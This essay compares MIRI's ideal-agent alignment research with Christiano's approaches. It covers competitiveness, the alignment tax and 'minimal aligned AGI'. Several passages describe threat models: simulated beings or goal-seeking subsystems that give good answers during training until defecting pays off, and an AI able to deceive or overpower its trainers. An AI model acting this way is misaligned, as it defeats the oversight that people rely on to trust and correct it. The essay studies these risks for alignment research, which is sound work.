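One intuition is that when a subject such as free will seems hopelessly confusing, people can often make progress by asking what kind of algorithm would produce the confusion. If they skip this step, they tend to leave the confusing part unexamined and work on everything around it. Taylor thought mainstream AI research often does this. For example, a researcher can train a network to guess which mathematical statements are true. The network may guess well, but the researcher still doesn't know how one should reason about unproved statements. Logical induction addresses that question directly.

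Minimax, a classic method for playing games, is Taylor's example of reasoning that people can follow. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose whether the player scores 5 or −3, and move B lets the opponent choose between 1 and 0. Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the worse score for the player, so it compares −3 with 0 and picks B. Anyone can repeat these steps and see why the program chose B. If researchers had an equally clear algorithm for intelligence in general, they could likewise explain why an AI that approximated it acted as it did. Without one, they would need some other reason to believe the AI was aligned, and Taylor found it hard to imagine what that would be.

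Another intuition concerns tasks without quick feedback. Taylor called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. Many important questions can't be scored that easily, but people have still found simple rules of reasoning that work on them, such as those scientists use to draw conclusions about galaxies nobody can visit. A developer could try to find such rules by brute force, searching for programs that do well on small tasks and hoping they also do well on large ones.

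Taylor thought this search could easily find something dangerous. A short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, notice that somebody is using their output, and give good answers until they can gain from giving bad ones. She put the chance that such a program yields an unaligned AI at more than one in a billion. Even a chance that small matters, because about 30 extra bits are enough to pick out one case in a billion, and any program that can do well on these tasks may be much longer than that. Christiano mostly agreed and favoured using ideal-agent theory to work on the problem, though in a different way from MIRI.

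### Competing by being better

A design that people understood would satisfy the competitiveness requirement if it also outperformed its rivals. MIRI had some reason to hope for this, because methods that resolve the confusing parts of intelligence might be much more efficient than methods that hide them. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, that were meant to be transparent and easy to align from the start. He did not plan to give up machine learning altogether, and one colleague understood him to expect a mixture of ordinary narrow systems and components unlike anything in contemporary machine learning.

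Christiano wanted aligned systems to keep up with unaligned ones, while Taylor understood Soares to believe that an aligned project had to get well ahead of everyone else. Dai suggested that Soares might have chosen this goal because he was pessimistic about what would happen if aligned systems only matched unaligned ones. Anyone who rejects the strategy-stealing assumption has the same reason to want a lead.

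Taylor's observation that safety researchers are few counts heavily against this answer. Suppose they make up 2% of all AI researchers and every researcher is equally likely to have the next important idea about capability. The chance that a safety researcher has it is 2%, and the chance that safety researchers have the next three is less than one in 100,000. To have an even chance of producing the next one, they would need to be, on average, 49 times as productive as other researchers. MIRI's argument implies that they might have an advantage, since they work on questions that others avoid, but it gives no reason to expect one so large.

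The details of good reasoning may also be messy. Taylor compared them to biology, which has a few large principles and an enormous amount of detail that does not follow from them. AI researchers have often tried to work out how people do something and write it down as a clean procedure, but this has not always produced the most capable system. Taylor took the success of deep learning as evidence that learning is usually the most effective way for AI systems to acquire good rules of reasoning. AlphaZero combines a hand-written search procedure with a learned network. People understand how it searches but not how its network judges positions, which is the hardest part of playing well.

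Developments since 2017 have supported Taylor's doubts. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large networks trained by gradient descent, not by a replacement derived from ideal-agent theory. A MIRI colleague reported in 2022 that Soares and Yudkowsky considered their past alignment research a failure. By the colleague's account, the work had produced some results, but too slowly to matter before powerful AI arrived. AI systems can now do some research, which may help the theorists, but developers of ordinary networks have the same help. A more principled method may still exist, but developers have little reason to plan on finding it in time.

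### Getting by with less capability

MIRI also had a plan that did not require its system to match the best available AI. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that a good long-term future would require a stable period in which humanity could decide what it wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the immediate danger from AI, probably with a new technology. MIRI thought a careful project could develop this technology fastest by using AI to automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.

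The project would give its AI only the capabilities needed for those tasks, since MIRI expected each additional capability to make alignment considerably harder. The appeal calls this "minimal aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Only the capabilities were meant to be minimal, and MIRI still wanted the project to make alignment its top priority and build in far more safety than seemed necessary.

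This plan relaxes the requirement on cost and performance. The system could use a hundred times as much computation as a commercial rival and be useless for most purposes, as long as it did its one job. But it would have to do that job in time. Measure time from the date when the careful project could have built a sufficiently capable system if it had ignored alignment, and let

- A be the delay that alignment causes,
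- S be the time needed to end the danger with the finished system,
- L be the project's lead, meaning how much later the nearest rival reaches the same capability, and
- G be the further time that the rival needs to build something catastrophic.

The plan works only if

A + S < L + G.

Suppose that alignment takes two years, ending the danger takes six months, and the project has a one-year lead over its rival. For the project to finish in time, the rival must need at least another year and a half to get from the minimal system to a catastrophic one. If any system capable of ending the danger could also cause a catastrophe, this gap, G, is zero and the project needs a lead of more than two and a half years.

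The size of A is therefore crucial. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) addressed people who accepted that an AI could be very intelligent without good goals, but doubted that aligning one would add much development time. He estimated that it would add at least 50% more time or two years, whichever is less, and supported this with a list of tasks that a careful project would probably have to do and a reckless one could skip.

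Some items on the list are extra parts, such as tools for monitoring the AI's reasoning and a second, separately trained AI that inspects the first. Others restrict how the programmers can work. They could not use an enormous network wherever it was convenient, because some parts of the system would have to remain understandable. They might be unable to rent computers from a cloud company, since they would not trust it with the code. The AI could improve only small pieces of itself, so people would have to write improvements that a reckless project would leave to its AI. People would also have to approve every major action, which would limit the AI to their pace.

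Yudkowsky did not think the conclusion depended on these details. Any team with a concrete safety plan would have a similar list, and something on it would probably take far more work than expected. Builders who do not fully understand a design also have to strengthen every part of it. Yudkowsky's example is the O-rings, rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's rockets. A team that does not know in advance that the seals will fail cannot save effort by strengthening only those.

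A more recent account of the plan, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, calls for a safety-conscious group with more than a year of lead time, far more resources than its rivals, and enough secrecy to keep them from catching up by copying its ideas. Even that lead may not be enough. If S and G are both zero and A is Yudkowsky's minimum, a one-year lead is enough only when the reckless path takes less than two years. Researchers at MIRI later estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the same assumptions, a lead that short is enough only when the reckless path takes less than one year.

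In 2017 MIRI also wanted the group to have trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of its own system, and did not believe that any existing project met all of MIRI's conditions. It expected that trying to align most approaches to AI afterwards would delay developers by several years, so it wanted researchers to steer the field early towards designs that were easier to understand. Hubinger's test of training competitiveness fits the plan well, because a method passes if a team can use it without losing its whole lead.

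Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether a limited task is easier to specify. In MIRI's standard example, an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Kosoy argued that "undesirable side effects" is a very complex concept, while the utility function of a given agent may have a fairly short mathematical description. Yudkowsky answered that people would have to train the AI while it was still weak enough to be safe, then rely on what it had learned once it could deceive or overpower them. He thought it would be much harder under these conditions to teach an AI everything people want than to teach it to accept correction.

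The plan would also give a small group enormous power. Soares agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better but did not think one was attainable. He wanted the group to end the danger and then let some fairer process decide what the future should be. MIRI's researchers have since proposed an international halt, which would provide the time needed by agreement rather than through one project's lead.

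### Training a fast system to imitate a slow one

Taylor suggested combining ideal-agent theory with Christiano's approach. Theorists would look for an algorithm, however slow, that finds simple, reliable rules of reasoning. Developers would then use something like an early version of iterated amplification to train a competitive network to approximate that algorithm. She called her picture of this vague, but it has the clear advantage that the theorists would not have to be better than everyone else at building capable AI, because the finished system would use ordinary deep learning.

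Minimax is again a simple example. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, which is easy for a computer, but looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. A developer could run minimax on easy positions, train a network to predict the results, and use the network for all other positions.

The network might be fast and accurate without having the guarantee that made the ideal algorithm attractive. That guarantee may be wrong even for the ideal algorithm. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, is a natural ideal, but Taylor described approximating it as one way to make an unaligned AI, because the programs it considers include some that simulate beings with their own goals.

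A second weakness is that the ideal algorithm can provide correct answers only where it is fast enough to run. In the chess example, the developer has correct answers for four moves ahead and has to hope that the network also does well at ten moves ahead. Iterated amplification is meant to help by having people and AI assistants answer the harder questions, but the network then imitates them instead of the ideal algorithm. A guarantee for the ideal algorithm applies to their answers only if someone can show that those answers match the algorithm's.

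Small average errors can also become large when somebody searches through the results. If the network badly overrates one plan in a million and a planner uses it to choose among a billion plans, about 1,000 will look far better than they are, and the planner is likely to pick one of them. Christiano's translation problem arises in the same way.

Finally, the network may learn something quite different from the algorithm it imitates. Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses* records an argument that ordinary AI development will produce systems with subsystems that are good at pursuing goals, and that each subsystem will probably have a more or less random goal. Such a subsystem could imitate the ideal algorithm perfectly throughout training if that served its goal. The developer would see only the matching answers, as with the honest and dishonest reporters in ARC's vault example.

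*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses stronger guarantees, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. It points to a type of learning algorithm that asks for help instead of guessing. In the simplest version, the learner starts with 1,000 possible rules, one of which is correct. It answers a question when all the remaining rules agree and asks a person when they do not. Every reply eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake, however long people use it. The share of questions that people have to answer falls towards zero, as Christiano's sublinear test requires.

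A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and a limit of that many questions is useless. The guarantee also fails if none of the rules is correct. Taylor called this type of learning a clean but impractical demonstration that a person can safely oversee much more work than they could do themselves. To make the guarantee practical, developers would need a much smaller set of rules that still contained a good enough one, and ideal-agent theory might help them find such a set.

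### Whether a cost test misjudges deconfusion

Defenders of MIRI's approach can object that competitiveness is the wrong test for its theories, because they are meant to improve understanding. MIRI's researchers called this aim *deconfusion*, meaning learning to think about a subject without running into contradictions or mysteries. The page *Deconfusion*, on a wiki about agent foundations, contrasts this work with research aimed at practical applications, and says the field believes that reliable applications will first need deeper understanding. On this view, logical induction tries to describe something that any good reasoner does, including a trained network. Its running time is no argument against it, because nobody proposed it as a rival to gradient descent.

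Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine is a good precedent from physics. It has to run infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power, but it sets a limit on the efficiency of every real engine. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/450, or one third, of that heat into work. Engineers use this result even though Carnot's engine would be useless as a product.

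Deconfusion could even lower the alignment tax. Part of the extra time Yudkowsky describes comes from strengthening every part of a system because nobody knows which one will fail. If developers could learn from a theory which parts mattered, they could leave the others alone. One should then judge the theory by how much delay it removes from real projects, not by how long it would take to run.

Even so, the results have to apply to the systems people build. Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine, whether or not its designer used the theory. Nobody has shown that trained networks resemble logical inductors closely enough for theorems about inductors to apply to them in the same way. Until someone does, the theory can affect the competitiveness of real systems only if developers adopt designs based on it, and they have not done so.

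MIRI's 2016 agenda was its most direct attempt to close this gap. Taylor and colleagues proposed eight research topics for systems similar to modern machine learning, such as imitating people reliably and pursuing a goal without optimising too hard. Citing Christiano, they raised essentially the competitiveness concern, warning that if alignment techniques failed to keep up with more intelligent systems, large gaps would open between what people could achieve safely and what they could achieve efficiently. But MIRI (2018) reported that it had reduced its work on the agenda during 2017, having found these problems less obviously tractable than its other research. It still considered them highly important, but it had moved away from the part of its research closest to the systems developers were building.

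In February 2017 Christiano wrote that researchers needed better abstractions for reasoning about optimisation, security and the pursuit of goals. He thought they might build acceptable systems with existing concepts but would need significant conceptual progress to analyse those systems convincingly. He also thought better concepts might lead them to different methods. His disagreement with MIRI was partly about which problems to start from. MIRI often began with a perfectly rational agent and looked for ways to make it realistic. Taylor reported that Christiano had a strong intuition against starting there, since an AI might help people with their everyday goals without a complete theory of rational decisions.

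Outsiders found it hard to judge between the two approaches. In 2017 the person leading technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was perhaps 75% confident that teaching AI to reason from human examples looked more promising than MIRI's research on ideal agents. Dai worried that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano's approach has since received much more scrutiny, including his own accounts of how iterated amplification could fail. But in 2019 AI Impacts still described his disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

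ARC's current work is also a kind of deconfusion, since its researchers are trying to find out what an explanation of a network is and still cannot define "mechanistic". But they drop any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training, which may lead them to abandon an idea that would have become practical later. MIRI's theorists could follow such an idea for years, but they could also spend those years on one that no developer could ever use.
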